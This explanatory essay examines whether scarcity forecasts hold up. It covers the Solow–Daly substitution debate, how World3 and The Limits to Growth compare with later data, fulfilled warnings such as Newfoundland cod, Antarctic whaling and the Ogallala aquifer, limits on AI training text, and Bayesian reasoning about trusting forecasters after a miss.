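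During that period, the poorest people go without, as labourers did in Bengal in 1943. Part of the fall in oil demand during the Hormuz crisis likewise came from hardship rather than thrift. A forecaster can therefore be right that a shortage will do great harm even if economists are right that it will eventually end.

### Can capital replace nature?

The ecological economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly thought the trouble went deeper than missing prices or slow adjustment. They objected to the way economists describe production. In a common model, output Q depends on capital K and a flow of natural resources R:

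Q = K^0.3 × R^0.05,

with labour held constant. (The exponents are illustrative.) If resource use falls by half, 12 percent more capital keeps output unchanged. If it falls by 99 percent, slightly more than twice the original capital is enough. Robert Solow, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on growth, showed in 1974 that an economy of this type can maintain constant consumption forever from a finite stock. The exponent on capital must be larger than the one on resources, the population must not grow, and capital must not wear out.

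Georgescu-Roegen called such results a conjuring trick because machines are made of materials and run on energy, so making more of them uses up the resources they are supposed to replace. He also appealed to the law of entropy, under which energy becomes less useful as people use it. Daly compared the model to a recipe in which more cooks and a bigger oven make up for missing flour. He thought capital and resources were mostly complements. Once fish are scarce, for example, another fishing boat adds nothing to the catch.

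In his 1997 reply to Daly, Solow accepted the entropy law but thought it had no practical importance over the short period economists study. He considered the essential substitution to be that of renewable resources for exhaustible ones, such as sunlight for oil. He had also never claimed that substitution must be easy. In his 1974 lecture on resources, he said that exhaustion is merely an event if substitution is easy, but that catastrophe is unavoidable if output per unit of resources has a firm upper limit close to the present level.

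Daly's criticism of the equation is convincing at the extremes, since no one can bake a full-sized cake from 1 percent of the flour, however much capital they have. Solow's point about timescale is equally strong for energy, because the sun will shine for billions of years. The open question is how far people can reduce their total use of materials before output falls. The histories of coal, copper and oil can't settle it, because in each case people replaced one material with another.

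## Has The Limits to Growth been refuted?

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) concluded that if growth continued as before, it would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. The conclusion drew on World3, a computer model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and industrialists. In the model, machines cannot make up for scarce resources for long, because extracting what remains ties up more and more of the machines. The hundred years end in 2072, so the main forecast is still open. The book did not predict that gold and oil would run out by the 1990s, though many critics have dismissed it on that ground. One of its defenders interpreted its best-known scenario as showing an industrial decline starting around 2015,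 and that decline has not happened.

### How World3 works

World3 tracks five main stocks: people, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. It does not divide the world into countries, and it combines all metals and fuels into a single resource.

Population and capital feed their own growth, since more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. Other feedbacks slow growth. When food per person falls, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Rising incomes lower the birth rate, though this can take a generation or two.

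In the best-known scenario, growth ends because of the rising cost of mining and drilling. Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, explains that extraction takes only 5 percent of the model's capital until about half of the original resource is gone. When 30 percent is left, it takes 50 percent. A simplified calculation shows why industry then shrinks. Capital grows each year at the rate

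s(1 − f)/v − d,

where f is the fraction of capital used for extraction, s the share of output that companies reinvest, v the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Take s = 0.35, v = 3 and d = 0.07 as illustrative values. Capital then grows by 4.1 percent a year while extraction takes 5 percent of it, stops growing when extraction takes 40 percent, and shrinks by 1.2 percent a year at 50 percent. Industry is in decline by then, although almost a third of the resource is still in the ground.

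Delays cause growth to overshoot instead of leveling off smoothly. Meadows and colleagues give the example of the pesticide DDT. If the world had gradually phased it out between 1970 and 2000, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. A population can also keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having fewer than two children, because so many people are still young. By the time growth stops, people have used up resources and eroded land that the larger population needs.

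### The standard run and the run with doubled resources

The "standard run" assumes that people's values and the way the world economy works stay as they were from 1900 to 1970. It also assumes that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Meadows and colleagues left the numbers off the vertical axes of their graphs and wrote that the exact timing of events was "not meaningful".

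Readers of the same scenario have dated its declines up to about ten years apart. According to Turner, industrial output per person falls steeply from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population falls from about 2030 by half a billion per decade. An article on the website Resilience puts the fall in industrial output in the mid-2020s and the fall in population in the mid-2030s.

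Meadows and colleagues also ran the model with twice as many resources. Growth lasts a little longer, but pollution then rises enough to raise the death rate and cut food production. They gave no date for this either. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) suggests that growth stops around 2030 in a later version of the run.

As in Bartlett's calculation, doubling the stock adds little time. If use grows by 4 percent a year, half the resource is gone by about 2014 and extraction costs start to rise. With twice the resources this happens in 2029, and with ten times the resources in 2068.

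The team then tried technical remedies. They cut resource use and pollution per unit of output by three quarters, doubled farm yields and gave everyone perfect birth control, all starting in 1975. Growth still ended before 2100. They avoided a collapse only when they also deliberately limited the growth of population and capital.

### Did the book predict that gold and oil would run out?

The charge rests on a table of 19 resources that Meadows and colleagues compiled from US Bureau of Mines figures. For each resource, they calculated how many years known reserves would last at constant use and at the projected growth in use, and how many years five times those reserves would last with the same growth. Adding these numbers to 1970 gives the years in which the reserves would run out.

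| Resource | Constant use | Growing use | Growing use, five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1981 | 1979 | 1999 |
| Oil | 2001 | 1990 | 2020 |
| Copper | 2006 | 1991 | 2018 |
| Tin | 1987 | 1985 | 2031 |
| Chromium | 2390 | 2065 | 2124 |

*The Limits to Growth* did not present either index as a forecast. It said actual availability would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either index could express, such as ore grades, mining technology, demand and substitution. It then modelled those factors for a resource like chromium, with a 400-year supply at constant use. In the model, buyers used less and switched to other metals as the price rose, and mining faded out after about 125 years. The book did forecast that most of the important non-renewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially.

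Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, traces the false charge to a 1972 review by three economists in *The New York Times*. He complains that some later critics quoted the column for growing use and ignored the one for five times the reserves. This defence is weak for gold, since even the later date was 1999. By 2026 the date based on five times the reserves had passed for eight of the 19 resources, and none of them has run out. The better defence is that *The Limits to Growth* stated its assumptions and said the calculation was too simple. But the book also invited the misreading, for example by saying that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth".

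The assumption about growth in oil use in The Limits to Growth was as wrong as the one about reserves. Its table lists reserves of 455 billion barrels. The world has produced about 1,250 billion barrels since 1970 and reports reserves of 1,573 billion today, together about six times the listed amount. But if use had grown by 3.9 percent a year, as the table assumed, the world would have used about 2,800 billion barrels by the end of 2025, roughly equal to that total.

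*The Limits to Growth* predicted "a desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if each person continued to need 0.4 hectares of farmland and population growth did not slow. Farmers then learned to feed people from much less land, so the first condition was not met and the shortage did not come.

### Comparing the scenarios with data

Turner, then at Australia's national research agency, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three of the 1972 scenarios: the standard run, the run with every technical remedy, and a "stabilized world" with deliberate limits on growth. He used eight variables: population, birth and death rates, food, industrial output and services per person, resources remaining, and pollution, which he measured by the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900.

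The standard run fitted the data best. In 2000 it was within about 5 percent of the data for food per person and 15 percent for industrial output per person. Its population figure was also close, but partly by luck, because birth and death rates had both fallen faster than in the model and the two errors offset each other.

The comparison was least informative about resources, whose depletion causes the collapse in the standard run. Turner counted only energy, because he assumed metals would not run short, and estimated that between 76 and 91 percent of the original stock remained in 2000. The standard run was slightly below the low estimate, while the technology run matched the high one. He calculated that even on the low estimate, extraction would not become noticeably more costly until about 2030.

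In his 2014 update, which used data to 2010, Turner warned that the early stages of collapse might come within a decade or have already begun. His figures for industrial output stopped in 2007, before the financial crisis. The economist Quiggin (2015), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, called naming 2015 "a pretty big call". World industrial output per person is now higher than it was in 2015. The death rate jumped in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID-19, not a lack of food and services, and has since fallen back.

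Herrington used data up to 2020 and the modellers' 2004 revision of World3. She added the run with doubled resources and two more variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which measures people's demands on nature. A scenario counted as a closest fit for a variable only if its level was within 20 percent of the data and its rate of change within 50 percent. When scenarios tied, she counted each one. The technology run had seven closest fits, the doubled-resources run six, the standard run four and the stabilized world three.

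Some of the trends fit badly, which these scores don't show. The next table, calculated from Herrington's results, gives the change in each scenario over the last five years of data as a percentage of the actual change. A perfect match is 100 percent, and a negative figure means the scenario moved in the wrong direction. Industrial output has two figures because she measured it in two ways.

| Per person, except population | Standard run | Doubled resources | Technology | Stabilized world |
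|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −242% | −179% | −93% | −175% |
| Industrial output | −7%, 10% | 36%, 105% | 38%, 108% | −8%, 5% |
| Welfare | −52% | 38% | 60% | 33% |
| Population | 58% | 72% | 75% | 48% |

Food per person was falling in all four scenarios, while the actual supply was rising. Under Herrington's rules this result was inconclusive, but it is more accurate to say that all four scenarios were wrong about food. In the standard run, industrial output per person had almost stopped growing, but actual output per person had not. This difference is the strongest evidence against the standard run because it comes from the years when that scenario starts to turn from growth to decline.

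Other researchers have refitted the model. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) calibrated it to the years 1995 to 2012. According to Herrington, they found that society had invested more in cutting pollution, raising food yields and providing services than the run with doubled resources assumes. In 2023 Nebel and colleagues recalibrated the original World3 to newer data. Such a close fit does not test the 1972 scenarios, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing the data. One user of the Nebel team's program had expected an economic slump that did not happen, and concludes in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* that the program can give only rough guidelines.

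Two later papers address the question with different models, and neither compares World3 with new data. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) uses equations that biologists developed for predators and prey. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) extends an existing model of how societies collapse.

### Does a good fit make collapse more likely?

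In every scenario of the 1972 book the world economy is still growing in 2000, as Turner himself points out. Data up to that year can therefore show that the world grew, but they can hardly show what comes next. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of collapse after seeing the data = odds before × P(data if collapse is coming) / P(data if it is not).

If steady growth is equally likely either way, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Data from after a turning point are much more informative. On Turner's dating, continued industrial growth after 2015 was unlikely under the standard run, so the growth that occurred counts heavily against that run. It counts much less against the run with doubled resources, which Herrington found had barely diverged from the technology run by 2020. The doubled-resources run ends in collapse, while the technology run ends in a moderate decline.

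The tolerances are also easy to meet. Meadows and colleagues mention a forecast of 7 billion people by 2000. The actual number was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 14 percent too high but would still have passed a 20 percent test.

Turner tried to test the cause of the collapse directly. Oil producers get back roughly 10 to 20 units of energy for each unit they use, which suggests that extraction takes 5 to 10 percent of all energy. He treats this as roughly equal to extraction's share of capital and finds that it matches World3 when half the resource is gone. But this checks only the part of the curve before costs soar. For extraction to take half of all capital, the energy return would have to fall to about 2 units for each unit used. The industry was due to spend $570 billion on oil and gas production in 2025, which is only about 2 percent of the world's investment. That figure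 leaves out coal and metals, but it is far below half.

Turner also considered whether shale might prevent the economic collapse in the standard run. When he kept extraction cheap until only about 10 percent of the resource was left, the collapse came one or two decades later and was steeper. This follows from his assumptions that extraction costs must eventually soar and that nothing replaces the resource. In his 2008 paper, he had accepted that switching to solar and other renewable energy would amount to having unlimited resources in World3.

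Pollution would then become the limit. Herrington treats the pollution crisis in the run with doubled resources as the equivalent of climate change, but the two match only loosely. In World3, life expectancy falls by 10 percent only when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level. On Turner's measure, that would mean about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, three times today's concentration. Climate change could do great damage long before that, so a good fit to the carbon dioxide record does not test the model's projections of how much harm pollution will do, or when.

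### The economists, the Sussex group and the modellers' replies

Economists such as Robert Solow objected in the 1970s that World3 had no prices to encourage saving and substitution. Solow also expected governments to tax pollution more as it got worse. Turner replies that the modellers based the response to scarcity on how the economy had behaved in the past, so they did not need to represent prices separately. That reply is reasonable for rising extraction costs, but the model's economy still cannot move from fuels to sunlight. The modellers have a stronger case on pollution. Herrington cites research showing that taxes still do not cover its full social cost.

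In a 1973 critique edited by the physicist Sam Cole and colleagues, a University of Sussex group argued that the model understated people's ability to invent solutions. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar objection to the 1992 version. The 1972 book did include generous technical improvements, but each happened only once. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year, a one-time cut in resource use per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level delays exhaustion by about 35 years. If resource use per unit of output instead fell by 5 percent every year, total use would shrink by about 1 percent a year, and a supply large enough for 250 years at the initial rate of use would never run out.

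The modellers answered by making technology respond to problems as they arise. In the 2004 version of the technology run, technology improves by up to 4 percent a year, and its rising cost causes a moderate decline but no collapse. This supports their claim that inventions are not free. It also supports much of the Sussex group's point, because faster progress turned a collapse into a milder decline.

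Turner dismisses Nordhaus's 1992 critique as technically mistaken because it judged single equations without the feedbacks that connect them. The Sussex group had also complained that World3 could not run backwards in time and failed tests designed for linear models, in which effects are proportional to causes. World3's defenders answer that a model of the future need not run backwards, and that linear tests do not suit a model full of thresholds and feedbacks. They are right about both, but World3 would still need evidence for its thresholds to pass the correct tests.

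In the 1970s two other critics, Vermeulen and de Jongh, changed three industrial settings by 10 percent from 1970 onward and got very different curves. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) takes this to mean that the team had to tune the model to get its published results. Turner repeated the experiment and found that industrial output per person still collapsed, after staying level for decades. He adds that the team had to fit all parts of the model to the data for 1900 to 1970 at once, which limits the choice of settings.

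His experiment supports the 1972 claim by Meadows and colleagues that changes in the numbers may shift the time of a collapse without preventing it. It also undermines his own warning about 2015. If a 10 percent change in three settings can postpone the collapse by decades, nobody can use the model to say that it is imminent.

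## Which scarcity warnings came true?

*The Limits to Growth*, *The Population Bomb* and the peak oil forecasts are famous partly because critics could point to predictions in them that had not come true. Warnings that come true tend not to be remembered as scarcity warnings. People remember the collapse of Newfoundland's cod fishery as overfishing, the depletion of Nauru's phosphate as colonial history, and the falling water levels in Kansas wells as a problem of water law.

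People can badly distort the record by retelling failed warnings as stories about scarcity more often than warnings that came true. As an invented example, suppose that 70 of every 100 scarcity warnings fail and 30 come true, and that people retell 60 percent of the failures but only 10 percent of the successes this way. They would then know of 42 failures and 3 successes, and would believe that 93 percent of warnings fail. Warnings that people acted on in time may also disappear from the record.

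A warning came true only if it preceded the shortage and depletion caused the shortage. British coal does not meet the second condition, because the mines' main problem after 1913 was a lack of buyers. At least five other cases meet both conditions.

### Newfoundland cod

For a century before 1950, fishermen took an average of about 250,000 tons of cod a year from the northern stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, without obvious harm. Then European trawlers began fishing the offshore banks where the cod gather to spawn. The catch reached 800,000 tons in 1968, and the stock collapsed for the first time. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast and planned to rebuild the stock by limiting the catch to about a fifth of the catchable fish each year.

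The stock grew until about 1984, and government scientists believed the plan was working. Inshore fishermen, who wait for the cod to come to the coast in summer, doubted it. In 1986 three biologists at Memorial University, working for an association of these fishermen, concluded that the government was overestimating the stock. The government later appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, the university's president. The panel's final report, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), found that fleets had been killing cod at least twice as fast as planned since 1977.

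Fisheries scientists express fishing pressure as a mortality rate, F. If no fish died of other causes, fleets would take a share 1 − e^(−F) of the stock each year. The panel put F at 0.45 or higher, which corresponds to at least 36 percent of the stock. It urged an immediate cut to 0.30 (26 percent) and then to 0.20 (18 percent).

The scientists had estimated the stock partly from how much trawlers caught for a given effort. This method works only if the catch rate falls in proportion to the number of fish, but cod gather in dense schools that skippers can still find when few fish are left. If, for example, the catch rate is proportional to the square root of the stock, it only halves when three-quarters of the fish are gone. If better sonar and nets double each boat's catching power over the same period, the catch rate does not fall at all.

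Harris suspected this kind of distortion, but also blamed misreported catches, unreliable research surveys and records that covered too few years. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) treats the trawler explanation as a hypothesis that still needed testing, and criticizes people for drawing lessons from the collapse without checking them all against data. According to Walters and Maguire's *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse* (1996), overly optimistic long-term forecasts encouraged the industry to build too much capacity, and overly optimistic yearly assessments led to catch limits that were too high.

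Bad estimates were only part of the cause. After correcting their figures, the government's scientists advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the fisheries minister allowed 235,000. In a paper held at Memorial University, Chisholm argues that politicians had used weak science to justify decisions they wanted for social and economic reasons.

Even Harris underestimated the danger. In February 1990 the panel saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, but the government closed the fishery on July 2, 1992. Owens reports in *Take the Long View* that the closure put 30,000 people out of work. It was supposed to last two years, but full commercial fishing did not resume until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

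Fishing is a likelier cause of the cod collapse than a natural drop in the survival of young cod, which some people blamed. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993 and found no drop in the number of young fish joining them. They calculated that they would almost certainly have noticed a drop of 20 percent, although their method depends on some of the same doubtful data.

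A living stock, such as fish, can also disappear faster than an oilfield runs down. Biologists often model fish stocks with the logistic equation that Hubbert applied to oil. In this model, a stock grows fastest when it is half the maximum size the sea can support. If, for illustration, that maximum is 4 million tons and a very small stock grows by 30 percent a year, fleets can take at most 300,000 tons a year indefinitely. If they instead take 360,000 tons a year from a stock of 2 million tons, the stock loses the first million tons in 12.5 years and the second in less than five, because fewer fish produce fewer young. A fixed quota set 20 percent too high can therefore look harmless for a decade.

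### Whaling

Whalers killed almost 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, even though kerosene, which is sometimes credited with saving the whales, had begun replacing whale oil in lamps in the 1860s. That substitute did not help once chemists had learned to turn whale oil into margarine. Whalers also had steam-powered catcher boats with explosive harpoons, which could take the fast species that sailing ships could not.

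Antarctic fleets killed more than 29,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season. After the Second World War, the International Whaling Commission set a total quota in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales or six sei whales. For years no country had its own share, so each fleet raced to kill as many whales as it could before the others filled the quota.

In 1960 the International Whaling Commission asked a small group of outside population scientists for advice. They recommended a ban on killing blue and humpback whales and a deep cut in the catch of fin whales. They predicted that without such a cut, the fleets would find only about 14,000 fin whales in the 1963–64 season. The commission set a quota of 10,000 blue whale units for that season, but the fleets caught only about 8,400, and the fin whale catch was almost exactly as predicted. Few scarcity forecasts have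 been so precise, perhaps because this one looked only a year ahead.

By the early 1970s perhaps 360 Antarctic blue whales remained, down from about 239,000 before whaling. Their numbers have since increased, as have those of many humpback populations, so even this reduction did not make recovery impossible.

Clear ownership might not have protected the whales. The mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that Hotelling's reasoning about oil also applies to animals. If a whale population grows by 5 percent a year and money earns 10 percent, an owner makes more by killing all the whales and investing the proceeds than by harvesting only the growth. The cost of finding the last animals usually prevents this, but fleets hunting fin whales also killed any blue whales they met.

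### Nauru and the High Plains

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that once had some of the richest phosphate ore in the world. Foreign companies began mining it in the 1900s, and from 1920 a commission of the British, Australian and New Zealand governments ran the mines. By the early 1960s officials expected mining to exhaust the phosphate and leave the island barely habitable by the 1990s. In 1964 Australia offered to move the population to an island off Queensland, but the Nauruans refused.

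Nauru became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mines, which for a time gave it one of the highest incomes per person in the world. The main deposits ran out in the early 2000s, about a decade later than forecast, and only smaller-scale mining of leftover ore continued. Miners had stripped about four-fifths of the island down to limestone pinnacles.

The Nauruans knew their phosphate would run out and saved for it in a trust fund. Government borrowing and bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, reduced the fund from more than A$1 billion to A$138 million by 2002. Farmers elsewhere hardly noticed the loss of Nauru's phosphate, because they could buy it from Morocco and other producers.

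The High Plains aquifer, also called the Ogallala, lies under eight American states from South Dakota to Texas. By 2019 farmers and other users had removed about 286 million acre-feet of its water, according to the USGS. (An acre-foot covers an acre one foot deep.) The loss was only 9 percent of the original amount, but it was uneven. Water levels have hardly changed in Nebraska, while in Texas they have fallen by more than 40 feet on average and by over 200 feet in some places.

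A 1982 study for Congress warned that water levels in wells over the southern part of the Ogallala Aquifer would keep falling and that farmers would have to stop irrigating much of the land. Farmers in parts of western Texas and Kansas have since had to stop. In 2013, David Steward and colleagues at Kansas State University estimated that pumping had already removed 30 percent of the water under western Kansas and would remove another 39 percent within 50 years. Rain replaces only about 15 percent of what farmers pump there, and an empty aquifer would take 500 to 1,300 years to refill.

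Farmers have little financial reason to save this water because they pay only to pump it. Raising an acre-foot by an extra 100 feet takes about 170 kilowatt-hours with a pump that is 60 percent efficient, which costs about $20 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. A farmer who saves water also leaves some of it for the neighbours to pump. Some Kansas farmers have agreed on joint limits in response. In one district they cut their use by about a quarter after 2013, mostly by putting less water on each field.

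### North Sea oil

Campbell and Laherrère's 1998 forecast failed for the world as a whole, but their article correctly predicted that oil production in Norway and Britain would peak around the turn of the millennium. Britain's production peaked in 1999 at about 2.9 million barrels a day, and Norway's peaked in 2001. By 2005 Britain was importing more oil than it exported, according to *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (Fiévet, Forró and colleagues, 2014). Britain now produces roughly 0.6 million barrels a day.

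British oil output fell by about two-thirds between 1999 and 2012 while prices rose sixfold, and investment reached a record in the following two years. Falling output despite high prices and heavy spending is what one would expect from depletion. Higher taxes have discouraged drilling recently, but they can't explain the earlier fall.

High prices did little partly because the remaining fields were small. Fiévet and colleagues cite Gaupe, a Norwegian field that cost $380 million to develop and held about $120 million worth of oil at $100 a barrel. They found that fields with less than about 10 million barrels lose money unless oil costs far more than $100 a barrel.

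They also found that standard methods underestimate how much oil is left. They modelled each field separately, with output t years after its decline begins equal to

f(t) = f₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β),

and then added simulated discoveries. If β is 1, the field loses the same percentage every year. If β is less than 1, the decline slows as the field ages. With τ at 10 years, for example, both a β of 1 and a β of 0.5 leave 37 percent of the original output after 10 years, but after 40 years they leave 2 percent and 14 percent. Their forecast of production up to 2030 was 45 percent higher than the standard one for Norway and 66 percent higher for Britain.

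A new discovery could still interrupt the decline. In 2010 explorers found Johan Sverdrup, one of Norway's largest fields, in waters where companies had been drilling for decades. Norwegian output rose after the field opened in 2019, though not to its old peak. The warning about the North Sea had the right date and direction, but anyone who predicted a steep, smooth decline repeated Hubbert's mistake.

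### Two cases that mislead

Many books describe Easter Island as a society that used up its resources and collapsed. In the best-known version, Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their forest, and hunger and war reduced their population from perhaps 15,000 or more before Europeans arrived in 1722.

Easter Island's forest did disappear, probably in part because rats ate the palm seeds, but the evidence that the population collapsed is now much weaker. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A large fall in population in the 1600s would have left a mark on the islanders' genetic diversity, and the researchers found none. The population seems to have grown until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about 1,500 people and smallpox killed many of those who remained.

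Archaeologists reached a similar conclusion from the island's rock gardens, where people covered the soil with stones to keep it moist. In a 2024 satellite survey, Dylan Davis and colleagues found less than a fifth of the garden area that earlier studies had reported, enough to help feed a few thousand people. Europeans estimated about the same number of inhabitants in 1722, so the population may never have reached 15,000 and then collapsed. Easter Island is therefore a case of severe depletion without the predicted collapse. It is also a poor test of scarcity forecasts, because nobody recorded a warning.

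Cordell and colleagues' forecast that phosphorus production would peak in 2033 was misleading because it relied on an estimate of reserves that soon changed. The International Fertilizer Development Center re-examined reports on Moroccan deposits shortly after the forecast, and in 2011 the USGS raised its estimate of world phosphate rock reserves from 16 billion to 65 billion tonnes, almost entirely because of Morocco. On a Hubbert curve with early growth of 2 percent a year, quadrupling the recoverable total delays the peak by about 70 years, to roughly 2100.

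However, nobody had discovered a new deposit. Joost Edixhoven and colleagues objected in 2014 that the revision counted material as reserves that earlier estimates had classed as resources. The 2033 forecast no longer holds, since it used the old reserves, but the revision doesn't prove that all 65 billion tonnes can be mined cheaply. Under the revised estimate, one country holds about 70 percent of the world's reserves, so an export ban or a war there could cause a shortage long before any peak.

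### Is AI running out of text?

Developers of AI language models first train them to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would have used all high-quality public text by 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028 in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and gave an 80 percent chance that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their estimate had grown, much as oil reserves do, because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and models could learn from the same text several times. In a 2024 talk quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said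 that "we've hit peak data".

Progress has since accelerated. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A shortage of text may not explain the slow years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes them to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining, and the later jump to two years of delayed work arriving at once. Models also improved during the slow years through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally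 well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on text has therefore not stopped progress, though it may have pushed developers towards other methods. The error figures can't show how near the limit is, because they combine the effects of data, computing power and better techniques. Data still matters a great deal. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that better data raised the efficiency of training 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold for better model designs.

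### What the fulfilled warnings have in common

The table compares the five fulfilled warnings with the two forecasts of global limits. The price column shows whether scarcity makes it more expensive to use up what is left.

| Case | Ownership | Price signal | Substitutes | Threshold | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern cod | Shared, with government quotas | Weak | Other food, but no other work for many towns | Possible | Regional |
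| Antarctic whales | Open to any fleet | Weak | Vegetable oils | Not reached | A whole ocean |
| Nauru phosphate | Foreign governments, then Nauru | World price, which hardly depended on Nauru | Other countries' ore, but no other income for Nauru | Never regrows | Local |
| High Plains water | Private rights to a shared stock | Pumping cost only | Crops that need only rain | Wells fail when the wet layer is thin | Regional |
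| North Sea oil | State, through licences | Strong | Imported oil | Never regrows | Regional |
| World phosphate | Mostly states and companies | Strong | None for crops | Never regrows | Global |
| Public text | Mostly open, some disputed | Weak | Synthetic text, reinforcement learning | None | Global |

Open access and weak prices help explain why the cod, the whales and the groundwater were depleted, since anyone who held back left more for others. But warnings can come true without these conditions, as they did for North Sea oil, which had owners and a world price, and for Nauru's phosphate, which had both after independence.

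Scale fits the cases better, since four of the five fulfilled warnings concerned a particular place. Buyers who can't get oil or phosphate from one place can usually get it from another, but that doesn't help the place that is running out. Local warnings also come true more often partly because world production can grow while many regions decline. World oil production, for example, grew while American output fell between 1970 and 2008. The whales are the exception. Whalers moved from one ocean to the next, and from blue to fin to sei whales, until few good hunting grounds were left.

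Consumers had substitutes in nearly every case, but the stock still ran down. A fishing town could lose its living even if nobody ran short of food or fuel.

A threshold below which a resource struggles to recover affects how long the damage lasts more than whether the warning comes true. Northern cod stayed scarce for decades, perhaps because predators take a larger share of a small stock, although continued fishing and a shortage of the small fish that cod eat could also explain it. The High Plains aquifer refills so slowly that, once drained, it would take centuries to recover even without such a threshold.

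Five cases that researchers and journalists already know as disasters can't show how often warnings come true, and they are too few to establish which features matter. Suppose half of all resources have a certain irrelevant feature. All five cases would still have it, or all lack it, one time in 16. With five such features, independent of each other, the chance that the cases all match on at least one is 1 − (15/16)^5, or 28 percent.

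Larger samples exist for fisheries. In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined more than 11,000 fisheries and found that collapse was about half as common where boats or communities owned a fixed share of the catch. Governments may have introduced these shares mainly in fisheries that were already better run, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. Still, their study is much stronger evidence that ownership matters, at least for fish, than the table provides for any of its five features.

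## What does a failed forecast show about the next warning?

A failed forecast counts against a new warning to the extent that the two share something that could have caused the error, such as a forecaster, a method, a set of data or an assumption. Forecasters were wrong about famine and oil, but that alone is not enough reason to dismiss a new warning, because warnings about cod, whales and groundwater came true.

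### The case for distrust

Few people can check a geologist's estimate or an ecologist's model, and many forecasts that later failed looked convincing when they were new. A sensible alternative is to look at how similar past forecasts, which statisticians call a reference class, turned out. If 2 of 20 similar warnings came true, a standard rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure gives the next warning a 3 in 22 chance of coming true, or about 14 percent.

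In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor offers a reason to expect the next warning to fail, which is that the public's appetite for stories of catastrophe keeps producing new ones. His examples from a century of popular fears include air war, overpopulation, exhausted resources and nuclear winter. In his account, careful writers show that a catastrophe is possible in principle, others announce that it is near, and the public loses interest after 20 or 30 years. He still thinks people should judge each warning on its technical merits.

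His argument is strongest if forecasters issue warnings whether or not there is a danger. Suppose 5 percent of resources will run short within 30 years. If forecasters warn about 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, a resource they warn about has a 17 percent chance of running short, up from 5 percent for resources overall. Most of the warnings would still be wrong, but they would be worth hearing. If forecasters instead warn about 80 percent of all resources, regardless of whether they will run short, the chance is 5 percent with or without a warning.

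According to Deming, Hubbert conceded at the United Nations conference of 1949 that past estimates of the world's oil had usually been too low, "and often grossly so", but argued that the new estimates were not comparable because geologists now had a detailed inventory of the world's sedimentary rocks. The world estimate he published seven years later also proved too low. The past errors would have helped him judge the new estimates, because geologists were still estimating what the methods of their own day could recover, and better maps did not change that.

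### How far should one miss lower trust?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect should be. Suppose a forecasting method is as likely to be sound as unsound. A sound method misses 40 percent of the time and an unsound one 90 percent. After one miss, the chance that the method is sound is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31.

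In this example, warnings from a sound method come true 60 percent of the time, and those from an unsound one 10 percent. Before the failed forecast, the method had a 50 percent chance of being sound, so the next warning had a 35 percent chance of coming true (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1). The failure lowers the chance that the method is sound to about 31 percent, and the chance that the next warning comes true to about 25 percent (0.31 × 0.6 + 0.69 × 0.1). The table continues the example.

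| Record so far | Chance the method is sound | Chance the next warning comes true |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts yet | 50% | 35% |
| One miss | 31% | 25% |
| Two misses | 16% | 18% |
| Three misses | 8% | 14% |
| One miss, then one success | 73% | 46% |

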